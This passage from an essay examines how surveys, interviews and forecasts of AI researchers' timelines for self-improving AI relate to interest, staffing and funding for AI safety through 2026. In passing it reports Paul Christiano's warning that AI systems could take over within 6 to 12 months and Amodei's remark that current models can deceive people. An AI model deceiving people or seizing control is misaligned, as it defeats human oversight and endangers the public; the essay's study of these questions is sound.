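Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they have not encountered the arguments, rather than because they have considered and rejected them. That may be partly right, but the correlations are small. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it.

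In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55 per cent of the 671 AI researchers asked thought that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Field's data give this view a little support, because the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts.

### AI companies and universities

Field's next study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), focused on automated AI research. It reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

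Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that faster AI progress would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Six raised the risk that the first company or country to automate its research would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

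Many participants were worried without expecting an intelligence explosion. Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 20 counted automated research among the worst risks, and 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, such as shortages of computing power or data. At least 11 must therefore have done both.

Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance. But a professor in the same study saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

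The two groups also differed in how freely they could talk about the subject. Everyone at the AI companies reported regular discussions of self-improving AI at work, and some said that their leaders encouraged them. One PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject in universities risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher said that academics feared losing funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who do not criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it.

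Participants gave two explanations for the disagreement, which could both be true. One researcher with experience inside the companies said that people there had watched AI improve for years and had repeatedly seen arguments against further progress turn out to be false. More sceptical participants replied that the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

The difference may look larger than it is because some academics, fearing for their reputations, say less at work about how worried they are. In the anonymous AI Impacts survey of 2023, researchers in universities and in industry gave the same median estimate of the risk of extinction, 5 per cent. However, the survey counted anyone employed by a company as "industry", and most of those people probably did not work at the few companies that Field and colleagues had in mind.

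The interviews are better for understanding people's reasons than for counting how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, or about one in seven. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Field alone developed the categories for the analysis, and the AI model Claude sorted the transcripts for the charts, including the one on risk. Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for internal use, but according to its results section, only half of the 20 people who answered clearly did.

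Participants who agreed about the danger often disagreed about what to do. They were divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers if AI crosses them. One objection was that the more precisely people define such a limit, the less it matches the risk they are worried about. But almost all participants favoured greater transparency, for example by requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research.

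### What could explain the link

At least four explanations would fit these results, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What one should find |
|---|---|
| A near date makes people interested in safety | People become more interested after their dates move closer |
| Interest in safety makes people expect AI sooner | Dates move closer after people take up the subject |
| Employers shape both | Views change after people join or leave an AI company |
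| People choose work that fits their views | New staff held these views before they were hired |

Testing any of these explanations requires knowing whether a person's estimated date or their interest in safety came first. None of the studies can show this, because Field's survey and the 25 interviews recorded each person's dates and concerns at about the same time, and AI Impacts drew a new sample for each round.

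Self-selection alone could produce a large gap in expectations between researchers at AI companies and those at universities. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers expect automated AI research within ten years, and nobody changes their mind. If 10 per cent of those 200 join AI companies, but only 2 per cent of the other 800 do, the companies hire 20 people who expect it within ten years and 16 who don't. Of the researchers who joined companies, 56 per cent would then expect it that soon, compared with 19 per cent of the rest.

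Some of the company researchers Field and colleagues interviewed said that "deep believers" do leave universities for AI companies. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, points out a similar selection effect in the whole profession, since people who think AI is promising are more likely to become AI researchers.

Even among people who work on AI risk, estimates can differ greatly between employers. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Rob Bensinger asked staff at several organisations how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what people intended. Respondents from his own employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), gave an average of 80 per cent, while those from OpenAI gave about 21 per cent. Only five respondents said they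 worked at the institute, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. It could arise because colleagues persuade one another or because each organisation attracts people who already agree with it.

Former employees' views could help separate these possibilities. If working at an AI company changes people's views, some of the change may fade after they leave. The four former company researchers in the 2025 interviews had mixed opinions about how clear the path to automated research was. But four people are too few to show a pattern, and some people leave a company because they never shared the views common there.

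There are also signs that interest in AI safety may influence people's estimates. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about extinction from AI gave it a median probability of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought about it only a little. Thinking about the subject may have made them more worried, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried, a possibility Grace and colleagues raise about a similar comparison. Safety researchers may similarly come to expect AI sooner because a near date makes their work seem more urgent and because they spend much of their time with people who expect AI soon.

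#### Evidence from experiments

Experiments can establish the order of events because the researcher controls what changes, and Field included a small one. Participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of four passages chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. The passages were Russell's argument about misaligned goals, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, a general warning about technology, and an ordinary news story about preventing the misuse of AI.

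Participants' opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. But only 87 participants reached that stage, about 22 per passage, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It is also unclear whether the passages changed anyone's estimate of when self-improving AI will arrive. One participant compared the reading's extrapolations to Kurzweil's and dismissed them. If the estimates did not change, the results cannot show how changing them would affect interest in safety.

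The AI Impacts surveys amount to a much larger experiment on dates, because they randomly assigned respondents to give either years or probabilities for HLMI. In 2023, those asked for probabilities put HLMI twice as far away as those asked for years. If expecting HLMI later makes people less interested in safety, the group asked for probabilities should also have shown less support for safety research. With 1,329 answers to the question about safety research, a difference of about 5 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance.

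A difference of that size would be good evidence that dates affect interest, provided respondents answered the questions about dates first. Finding no difference would be much weaker evidence of no effect, because the wording may change only the numbers people write down without changing what they expect.

Longer conversations may have more effect than short readings. When Gates contacted the interviewees again five or six months later, 51 per cent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said the interview had led them to do something new at work. These results are self-reported, and Gates had no comparison group. The interviews also covered both timelines and dangers, so it is unclear which made the difference.

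In a better experiment, researchers would give a random half of the participants new evidence about when AI might arrive, without mentioning its dangers. They would then measure all participants' estimated arrival dates and interest in safety. If the evidence brought estimates forward by five years on average and raised support for safety research by 4 percentage points, support would have risen by 0.8 points for each year. The researchers could also offer participants a place on a safety course and record who accepts, since more people approve of safety work than take it up.

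Repeated surveys of the same people could address explanations that an experiment cannot easily test, such as the effect of changing jobs. If the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panellists about their interest in safety, it could check whether those whose forecasts changed most after METR's report on Anthropic became more interested. It could also check whether panellists who took jobs at AI companies had expected AI sooner than their colleagues did before changing jobs.

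## How demonstrations of partly self-improving systems change experts' dates

No good experiment shows what changes researchers' estimated dates, but surveys of researchers before and after the release of striking new AI systems provide a rough test. Ben Goertzel expected one convincing prototype to make the world take human-level AI seriously, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that no demonstration would do so in time.

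### A Sputnik or a missing fire alarm

Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped run the 2009 conference survey, had a design for human-level AI but too little money to build it. In *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?* (Goertzel, 2010), he estimated that 33 people could build an "AGI toddler", a virtual or robotic system, in about five years for $25 million. People would then teach it, study it and develop it further.

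Several wealthy people had told Goertzel they would fund his project if they were confident it would succeed. But if they asked an AI expert at their local university, the expert would probably say that human-level AI was centuries away. Even Kurzweil's date of 2029, which many considered radical, gave an investor no reason to think about it before about 2025. Goertzel concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration impressive enough to do for AGI what the Soviet satellite had done for space flight, and to bring in money for his project and its rivals.

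He saw that this was circular, since he needed money to build the demonstration that would attract money. He thought his team had built perhaps 40 per cent of the design, but a brain that is 40 per cent complete does not do 40 per cent of what a whole brain does, so a project like his could be well advanced and still have little to show an investor.

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from a psychology experiment in which students see signs of a fire. Students who were alone acted 75 per cent of the time, but students hesitated when the people around them seemed calm. Yudkowsky thinks they hesitated because they were afraid of looking foolish, not because they doubted there was a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people respond to it readily because they won't look foolish for leaving when it rings.

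He argued that AGI has no such alarm. He was criticizing people who wanted to postpone safety work until AGI was closer. If they were waiting for an event that would make concern respectable, they might wait until it was too late.

The record of earlier proposed signs supports him. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an AI safety Q&A page, lists feats that people once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and driving a car. AI has now done all of them, but few people took any of them as the signal. LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment* calls the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov a Sputnik moment for "narrow" AI, which is built for a single kind of task.

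The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. Goertzel was mostly concerned with whether investors would believe AGI was feasible, and Yudkowsky with whether people would feel free to worry about it. A demonstration could persuade investors and still leave worried researchers afraid of ridicule.

Goertzel's and Yudkowsky's arguments also favour doing safety research before the demonstration. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AGI Sputnik moment*, Goertzel and Joel Pitt expected development to become so rapid afterwards that attempts at regulation would be futile or dangerous. Yudkowsky argued that there would be no signal to start the research. But Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about what research to do. In 2010, Goertzel dismissed the theory of Friendly AI as having made no progress at all, and he expected to learn more by building and testing AGI systems.

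### Which milestone would convince a researcher

In interviews in 2011 and 2012, Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, asked researchers whether they could think of any milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. The first four of the five answers in the table are from *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #2*, and the last is from his interview with Abram Demski, then a PhD student.

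| Researcher | Even chance of human-level AI by | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson | 2050 | No single one, because intelligence involves many abilities |
| David Plaisted | No date | None; it depends on how many abilities interact |
| Peter Bentley | No date | Too many advances needed to describe |
| Hector Levesque | No date | Reading comprehension at the level of a 10-year-old |
| Abram Demski | 2027 | None, because predictions about AI have mostly been wrong |

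Two of the experts gave dates, but only Levesque, who had declined to give one, named a milestone. Demski's reason also counts against his own estimate, which he admitted had halved and doubled in his mind within a few minutes.

Levesque's milestone shows that even one that sounds clear can be hard to apply. Programs first beat the human score on a well-known reading test in 2018. If that counted as reading as well as a 10-year-old, human-level AI should have arrived within five years, by 2023. If one of the chatbots of 2023 was the first system to read that well, the five years end in 2028. Researchers who had agreed on the milestone in 2012 could still have disagreed about whether it had been reached.

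Some of the answers suggest that a demonstration should matter. Plaisted said he was not worried because the problems of AI seemed so difficult at the time. Levesque said concern about the risks was low because the technology was well behind earlier predictions. Nilsson wanted to spend a little more on safety immediately, then "much" and "vastly" more as AGI came closer, which depends on people noticing that it is closer.

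Five answers are too few to represent the field, but the interviews as a whole suggest that dates were easier to get. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) reports that 20 of the 37 people Kruel interviewed gave a full set of years. Their median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level AI were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Kruel later dropped the milestone question, which is missing from the final list of questions in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020).

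The Forecasting Research Institute returned to the problem with a more systematic method in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). In a conditional tree, the probability of each event depends on earlier events. The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which future events would be most informative about the risks of AI, and the interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Such a list helps an individual decide in advance what should change her mind, but it doesn't provide a single warning sign that everybody recognises.

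### ChatGPT and the thirteen-year change

The AI Impacts surveys are the largest test of how demonstrations change a whole field's estimates. Between 2016 and 2022, AI systems taught themselves to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, predicted protein structures and learned to write fluent text. The surveys' date for HLMI moved by one year over that period. It then moved by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released between the two.

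In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*, Grace calls ChatGPT the most salient explanation for why researchers came to expect AI sooner. The size of the effect surprised her, because researchers already had access to language models and ChatGPT was a fairly modest technical step beyond them. She suggests two reasons it might still have changed their minds. AI is a large field, so a researcher who works on robots or scheduling may not have known what language models could do. Researchers may also have been responding to one another, since being surrounded by people who seemed to expect AI sooner gave them some reason to expect it sooner too.

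Grace's second explanation resembles a fire alarm, since it depends on seeing other people react. But she points out that people also talked much more about human extinction in 2023, yet researchers' estimates of that risk barely changed. If researchers were simply following the public conversation, both their dates and their risk estimates should have changed. Perhaps they gave more weight to other people's opinions when they could try the product themselves, whereas nobody could test a claim about extinction.

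ChatGPT may also have given researchers good technical reasons to revise their dates, but then they should have expected many particular tasks sooner as well, and their dates for those tasks hardly changed. The wider sample in 2023 probably does not explain the change either, since it made little difference to the answers. The surveys cannot show how much of the change was due to ChatGPT, because the more capable GPT-4 and several open letters about AI risk also appeared before the second survey.

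Some prominent researchers changed their estimates by more. Time reported in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, had abruptly come to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years. As their estimates moved earlier, both also began to warn publicly about AI's dangers.

Although ChatGPT did not do AI research, it led some researchers to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner. It did less to raise concern about the danger, because most of those researchers did not come to think HLMI was more dangerous.

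### Forecasts before and after o3

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, with 421 respondents after filtering. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 during the survey, on 20 December. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that forecasts made after the announcement were generally higher than those made before it.

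The clearest case was FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best AI score had been 2 per cent until o3 scored 24 per cent. Before the announcement, the median respondent had expected a lower score at the end of 2025, so AI made more than a year's expected progress within weeks.

Part of the later increase was automatic, because the best score on a benchmark cannot fall. Suppose a respondent had expected scores to rise by 18 points during 2025, from 2 to 20 per cent. If she expected the same rise after o3, she would answer 42 per cent, more than double her earlier forecast, without having changed her mind about the pace of progress. The two groups also contained different people, and Epoch AI notes that AI Digest updated the reference scores in the questionnaire partway through. The comparison shows that these forecasters responded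 quickly to a surprising result, but it does not show that they brought forward their dates for HLMI.

Many participants had little room to move their dates earlier, because half already expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90 per cent expected it by 2040, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Most had come through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, so they were already following the subject.

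The median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on four of the five benchmarks and too low on the fifth, a test of cybersecurity skills.

Respondents were much less accurate about how the public would react. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 per cent did. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, nearly double the forecast. In that year at least, better AI attracted customers faster than it raised public alarm. However, the polling question does not count people who worry about AI but consider inflation or immigration more important.

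### Nine months on the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to its expert panel twice, in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026, so it didn't have to infer changes of mind by comparing different people before and after an event. It asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are a level 7 technology ("of the decade"), electricity is level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10.

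Panellists divided their probability among the levels, and the institute calculated each person's average. The table shows the means for panellists who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

During those nine months, AI overtook one of the panel's own long-range forecasts. Yet 74 per cent of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The others moved by more than a point, with 15 per cent of participants going up and 11 per cent going down.

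The mean changed little, but the outcome people considered most likely changed more clearly. The share of experts who gave the highest probability to "technology of the century" grew from 38 to 53 per cent. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". Superforecasters moved further than experts, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. This could be because superforecasters are practised at revising forecasts, or because they started lower.

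An impact score is an imperfect substitute for a date, because a panellist who moved her date for AGI from 2060 to 2045 might not change her answer about 2040. The question about 2040 was the first the institute had repeated, so there was no earlier AGI date to compare with the panel's 2050.

### The revisions of November 2026

More direct evidence about self-improvement came on 5 November 2026, when METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Within two weeks, several professional AI writers published new forecasts. The AI Futures Project gave the most precise one, moving its date to 2027.

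The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made one of the largest changes to his estimate. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published eight days after METR's report, he expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months.

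METR's finding was only one of his reasons. He had been changing his mind for about three months, partly through debates. He says that AI's progress in mathematics was especially important. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each.

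Patel argues that this kind of ability matters even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a proof without new ideas may be worth little to them. AI companies mainly want to know which changes make a model better, and a system that keeps combining known ideas could find many of them. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was introduced in 2017. Much of the groundwork already existed, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

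Toby Ord objected that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good answer if AI research needs few new questions. But a mathematical system can often check a proof with little computation, whereas testing a promising change to a model may take a lot of computing power. The analogy gives some reason to expect automated AI research soon, but it does not settle the dispute about computing power.

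The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an even more urgent forecast in three days of talks and an interview with Patel. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thinks very rapid progress is close and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. His forecast is a warning about what could happen soon rather than a median date, so it is hard to express as a change of a certain number of years.

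Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought the revisions went in the right direction but that some people went too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Mowshowitz also acknowledges that there are many sceptics. Tadepalli and Naam, for example, engaged with the new evidence in detail and still doubted the forecasts.

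### Was the evidence already there?

Mowshowitz complains that many of these people were correcting an earlier failure, and that they should have made a large part of the change months before. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how much AI was speeding up their work, and he asks what anyone expected METR to find.

The public record partly supports him. In September, OpenAI reported that the tenth of its researchers who used AI most had gone from about $1,000 of AI coding work a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Patel cites both figures. Anyone who believed these reports had evidence of rapid change two months before METR published.

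But people had good reason to give METR more weight than the companies. Suppose an observer thinks it 50 per cent likely that progress has doubled. A company benefits from suggesting that it has, whether or not this is true, so it would do so with 90 per cent probability if progress had doubled and 60 per cent if it had not. The company's statement in September therefore raises her confidence to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent. If METR would confirm a real doubling 80 per cent of the time and a false one 20 per cent of the time, its confirmation in November then raises her confidence to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or 86 per cent.

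If she had been 95 per cent sure that METR would confirm the doubling, its report could have raised her confidence from 60 to at most 63 per cent (0.60/0.95). Someone who makes a large revision after a report they called predictable either had the earlier forecast wrong or did not really expect the report. The AI Futures Project seems not to have expected it, since its model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance. Mowshowitz's complaint applies more fairly to people who had privately expected the result but waited for METR before changing their public forecasts.

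Yudkowsky's account would predict this kind of waiting. A researcher who announces in September that superintelligence may be a year away risks looking foolish, but in November she can cite METR and several well-known people. One reader of the essay on LessWrong had suggested that somebody might build something like a fire alarm for AI. An outside group that measures progress inside a company and publishes the result is close to that idea. METR's result seems to have worked as an alarm for a small community that already knew what it meant, but it is too early to tell whether anyone else noticed.

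### Why surveys of the field move less

Commentators seem to change their dates by far more than survey respondents do, but the comparison is partly unfair. People who cut their forecasts by ten years write essays about it, while those whose forecasts have not changed usually write nothing. Surveys count both groups, as well as people who have become more sceptical, such as 11 per cent of the expert panel.

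A median also shifts little when only some people change their minds. Suppose a quarter of a panel expects AGI by 2039 and half expects it by 2050, with dates spread evenly in between. Then one in ten members, chosen at random, becomes convinced that it will arrive in 2030. The panel's median moves only to late 2047, because some of those members already expected AGI before then and the other nine tenths of the panel kept their dates. Someone who read only essays by the members who changed their minds would think the panel's estimate had moved decades earlier.

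Some of the difference also comes from how closely people follow the evidence. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project study new evidence as it appears, whereas fewer than one in ten respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Most AI researchers have probably not read METR's report, but almost all must have heard of ChatGPT. A product that anyone can try is therefore much more likely to change estimates across the field than a technical finding that depends on confidential data.

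People also react to evidence about whatever their own forecasts depend on. The AI Futures Project's model takes the speed of research as an input, so a measurement of that speed directly changed its date. Patel was thinking about what AI could discover, and he could see its discoveries in mathematics. Neither result is very relevant to someone who expects robotics or data from the physical world to cause the delay.

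The largest measured change in dates across the field came in 2023, after the release of a chatbot that did no AI research. Evidence of self-improvement has so far mainly changed the dates of people who were already watching for it. But no published survey has collected dates from the wider field since METR's report, and the expert panel last gave its AGI date six months before that report. The next round of either could show a change as large as the one in 2023.

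## Where researchers and money went

Changing jobs or giving money is a bigger sacrifice than supporting safety research in a survey. The number of people working on AI safety and the funding available to them have grown many times over since 2014, but this growth doesn't closely match the timing of changes in experts' estimates.

### People who work on safety

In the early 2000s, the AI safety field was little more than Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute followed in 2005. In 2014, it and the Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still did almost all of the work, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

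The forum writer Stephen McAleese made the best-known headcounts since then and gives the totals in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*.

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Governance, policy and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

McAleese counts full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. He includes only organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute a lot to it.

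ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 came between the two counts, but the number of technical researchers grew no faster than before. McAleese estimated in 2022 that it was rising by 28 per cent a year, and over the next three years it rose by 26 per cent a year. Governance, policy and advocacy grew faster. The number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also rose, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

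Some of the growth in policy work has little to do with timelines. In 2025, about 85 of the non-technical staff worked for three government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States, all set up since 2023. The European one helps enforce the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed before ChatGPT existed.

Some of the growth may also come from more thorough counting. About 300 of the non-technical staff in the 2025 count worked at organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese found only 100 non-technical staff in the whole field. Either those organisations tripled their non-technical staff or he missed many of them the first time.

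People also disagree about whom to include. A reader of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese's 2022 post, objected that CSET had well under ten researchers focused on safety. In 2025, a member of a Berkeley research centre said the centre had about 18 technical safety staff, not 10, and that many academics work on safety without using the label. The totals are best read as counts of staff at known safety organisations, and the number of people doing relevant work is probably higher.

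### Money for safety

No single series covers the whole period, so the table combines several counts.

| Year | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligence |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | The same |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same, forecast early in the year |
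| 2023 | $80 million | Safety grants by three large funders |
| 2024 | $81 million | Safety grants by the same three funders |
| 2024 | $111 million | Safety grants by a wider list of funders |
| 2025 | About $550 million | Grants by a different list, including some for other catastrophic risks |
| 2026 | About $1.8 billion | The same list, expected for the full year |

The early figures come from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which counted money when organisations spent it rather than when donors promised it. Spending nearly doubled each year from 2014 to 2016, although AI researchers surveyed in 2016 still predicted HLMI in 2061. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and grants from the Future of Life Institute then paid for many small technical projects. A persuasive book and a few donors were apparently enough to make the field grow quickly, even without a forecast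 that HLMI was near.

The amount of research grew more slowly than the spending. Several researchers moved from nonprofits to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where each was counted as costing $300,000 a year. Such a move could raise the spending total without adding any research.

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* takes its figures for 2023 and 2024 mainly from funders' grant databases. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Its charitable fund, which had given about $32 million to AI safety between February and August that year, made no more grants. The loss of this funding hides any immediate effect of ChatGPT on donations.

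There was no obvious delayed effect either. Coefficient Giving increased its safety grants from about $46 million in 2023 to $64 million in 2024. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly gives away the money of the investor Jaan Tallinn, cut its own from about $30 million to $13 million. Grants from the smaller Long-Term Future Fund hardly changed, so the total for the three funders stayed almost flat.

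Governments and companies responded faster. In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. That autumn, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million safety fund, and in December OpenAI announced another $10 million in research grants.

Philanthropic funding then seems to have grown sharply. The *AI safety funder bulletin* from mid-2026 lists figures for eleven funders that total about $550 million for 2025. This fivefold rise from 2024 overstates the growth, because Coefficient Giving's $400 million includes grants from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. A cleaner comparison comes from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure.

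The expected total for 2026 is more than three times that of 2025, but much of it is projected. For example, Longview's reported total rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, and the bulletin doubles this to estimate the full year. By contrast, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20–40 million, after giving $35 million in 2025.

Philanthropic funding grows faster in 2025 and 2026, two or three years after ChatGPT. METR's November report on Anthropic cannot have caused this, because funders had already made these plans. Earlier signs of automated research may have influenced them, but rising wealth did too. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no grants on the list in 2025 and could give $250 million in 2026. That is about a fifth of the expected increase, and the foundation can afford it because OpenAI has become so valuable.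 Donors whose shares have risen may give more to safety without changing their minds about when a seed AI will arrive.

### Money for more capable AI

The money promised in 2023 included about $80 million in grants from the three funders, about $125 million for the British taskforce, $20 million in the two industry funds, and $15 million of public money over two years from the US National Science Foundation. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* also estimates that the safety teams at four AI companies cost about $32 million a year, based on the number of researchers, their average pay and an equal amount for other costs. The total is about $270 million.

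In the same year, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, or about 37 times as much. The ratio for the whole industry was higher, since this counts only one investor in one company. But some of Microsoft's money would pay for running existing products or for safety work, and both figures include promised money that would take more than a year to spend.

The sums are far larger now. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts future computing commitments at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. Spread evenly over ten years, these commitments would come to about $165 billion a year, roughly 90 times the safety grants expected in 2026. Even if only a tenth of the computing went to developing new models, that share would be about 9 times the grants. Neither ratio is directly comparable with the one for 2023, because the grants leave out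 what companies spend on their own safety research.

Some of this money directly funds attempts to build a seed AI. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. Both companies also do safety research, but unlike Yudkowsky's institute, which once aimed to build a seed AI, they have customers and investors who pay for more capable models.

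#### Whether a demonstration helps on balance

The amount of safety work people finish before a seed AI arrives matters more than a lopsided ratio, which does not by itself show that an impressive demonstration harms safety. If a demonstration doubles the number of people working on safety but halves the time left, they will do the same amount of work as before.

McAleese's counts allow a rough test of whether ChatGPT increased the total amount of safety work. Had the whole field kept growing at 28 per cent a year, it would have grown from 400 people in 2022 to about 840 in 2025. The actual count for 2025 is 1,100, which is 31 per cent higher. The test assumes that ChatGPT caused all of that difference and that the field stays 31 per cent larger than it would have been. On those assumptions, ChatGPT increased the total work done from 2025 onwards only if it shortened the time left before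 self-improving AI arrives by less than 24 per cent (1 − 1/1.31).

If a seed AI arrives in 2047, ChatGPT helped safety overall unless it brought that date forward by more than about seven years. If one arrives in 2030, an acceleration of a year and a half would cancel the gain. A demonstration like ChatGPT is much more likely to do net harm when arrival is early, because even a small acceleration then takes up a large share of the remaining time.

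Nobody knows how much ChatGPT shortened the time until self-improving AI. The thirteen-year change in the survey date for HLMI measures a change in opinion, and ChatGPT may have shown researchers that AI was already closer than they thought. If so, it brought in safety workers without shortening the time much. But if it set off investment that would otherwise have come years later, the lost time could outweigh the benefit of the extra workers. The test also treats a policy adviser and a technical researcher as equally useful, which matters because most of the extra people went into policy and advocacy.

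### From theory to current models

Safety research has changed in content as well as size. In 2014, the field was split roughly evenly between broad strategy work at the Future of Humanity Institute and theoretical research at MIRI, which gave little attention to deep learning, the method behind today's AI. By 2025, only about 12 of the 620 technical staff in McAleese's count worked at organisations he classed as doing theory or "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and pursue goals. The largest specialised areas were language model safety and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

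MIRI itself changed course. McAleese lists its technical research as ending in 2024 and its advocacy as beginning that year.

The move towards current models began when most experts still expected a long wait, so short timelines may be only part of the reason for it. In early 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism was already urging the field to train more people to lead work on "Concrete Problems", a research agenda closer to mainstream machine learning than MIRI's.

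Another reason is that the models became worth studying. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have used the extra time well. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Today's models can do both, so researchers can learn much more from them about how alignment fails (Amodei, 2026). Legg made a similar point to Yudkowsky in 2008, and it would hold even if a seed AI were decades away.

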